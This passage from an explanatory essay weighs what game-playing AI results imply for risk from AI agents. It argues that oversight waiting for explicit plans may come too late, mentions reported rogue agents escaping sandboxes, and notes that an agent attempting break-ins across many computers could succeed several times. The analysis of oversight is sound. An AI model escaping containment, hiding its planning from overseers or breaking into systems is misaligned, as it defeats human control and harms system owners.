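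Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate what AI can do at work. Most benchmark tasks are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks. At work, a model also has to gather the relevant context itself. Games give AI agents some of the same advantages as benchmarks, and these are often missing in the open world.

### More concern or less?

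The game results can be a reason for more concern, because they show that training can produce skilled action without visible deliberation. An overseer who waits for an agent to plan explicitly may therefore wait too long. The agent may have stored the results of earlier search in its weights, as happens in amortized optimization, and it would then have no plan to write down.

Skill at a game does not mean skill at pursuing any goal. Search-free networks became strong by practising one game an enormous number of times under fixed rules. Their skill also has gaps, as the Chess960 games against Stockfish and the cyclic attack on KataGo show. The results give no evidence that such a network could manage a long, unfamiliar project that it can attempt only once.

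The same weaknesses can be a reason for less concern. Most of these networks gain hundreds of Elo points from search, and their skill is narrow, so an agent without explicit look-ahead seems likely to fail in the open world.

Current language-model agents look ahead, so the limits of search-free networks don't directly apply to them. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun attributes recent cases of rogue AI agents to leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A leak can explain how an agent got out, but not what it was able to do afterwards.

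An agent with serious weaknesses can still cause harm. KataGo loses to an amateur who knows the cyclic attack, but it beats professionals who don't. The Lichess results for Chess960 suggest that people also become weaker in unfamiliar conditions. And an agent doesn't have to be reliable when failed attempts do little to set it back. If an attempt to break into a computer works one time in a hundred, an agent that can try a thousand computers will probably get into several.
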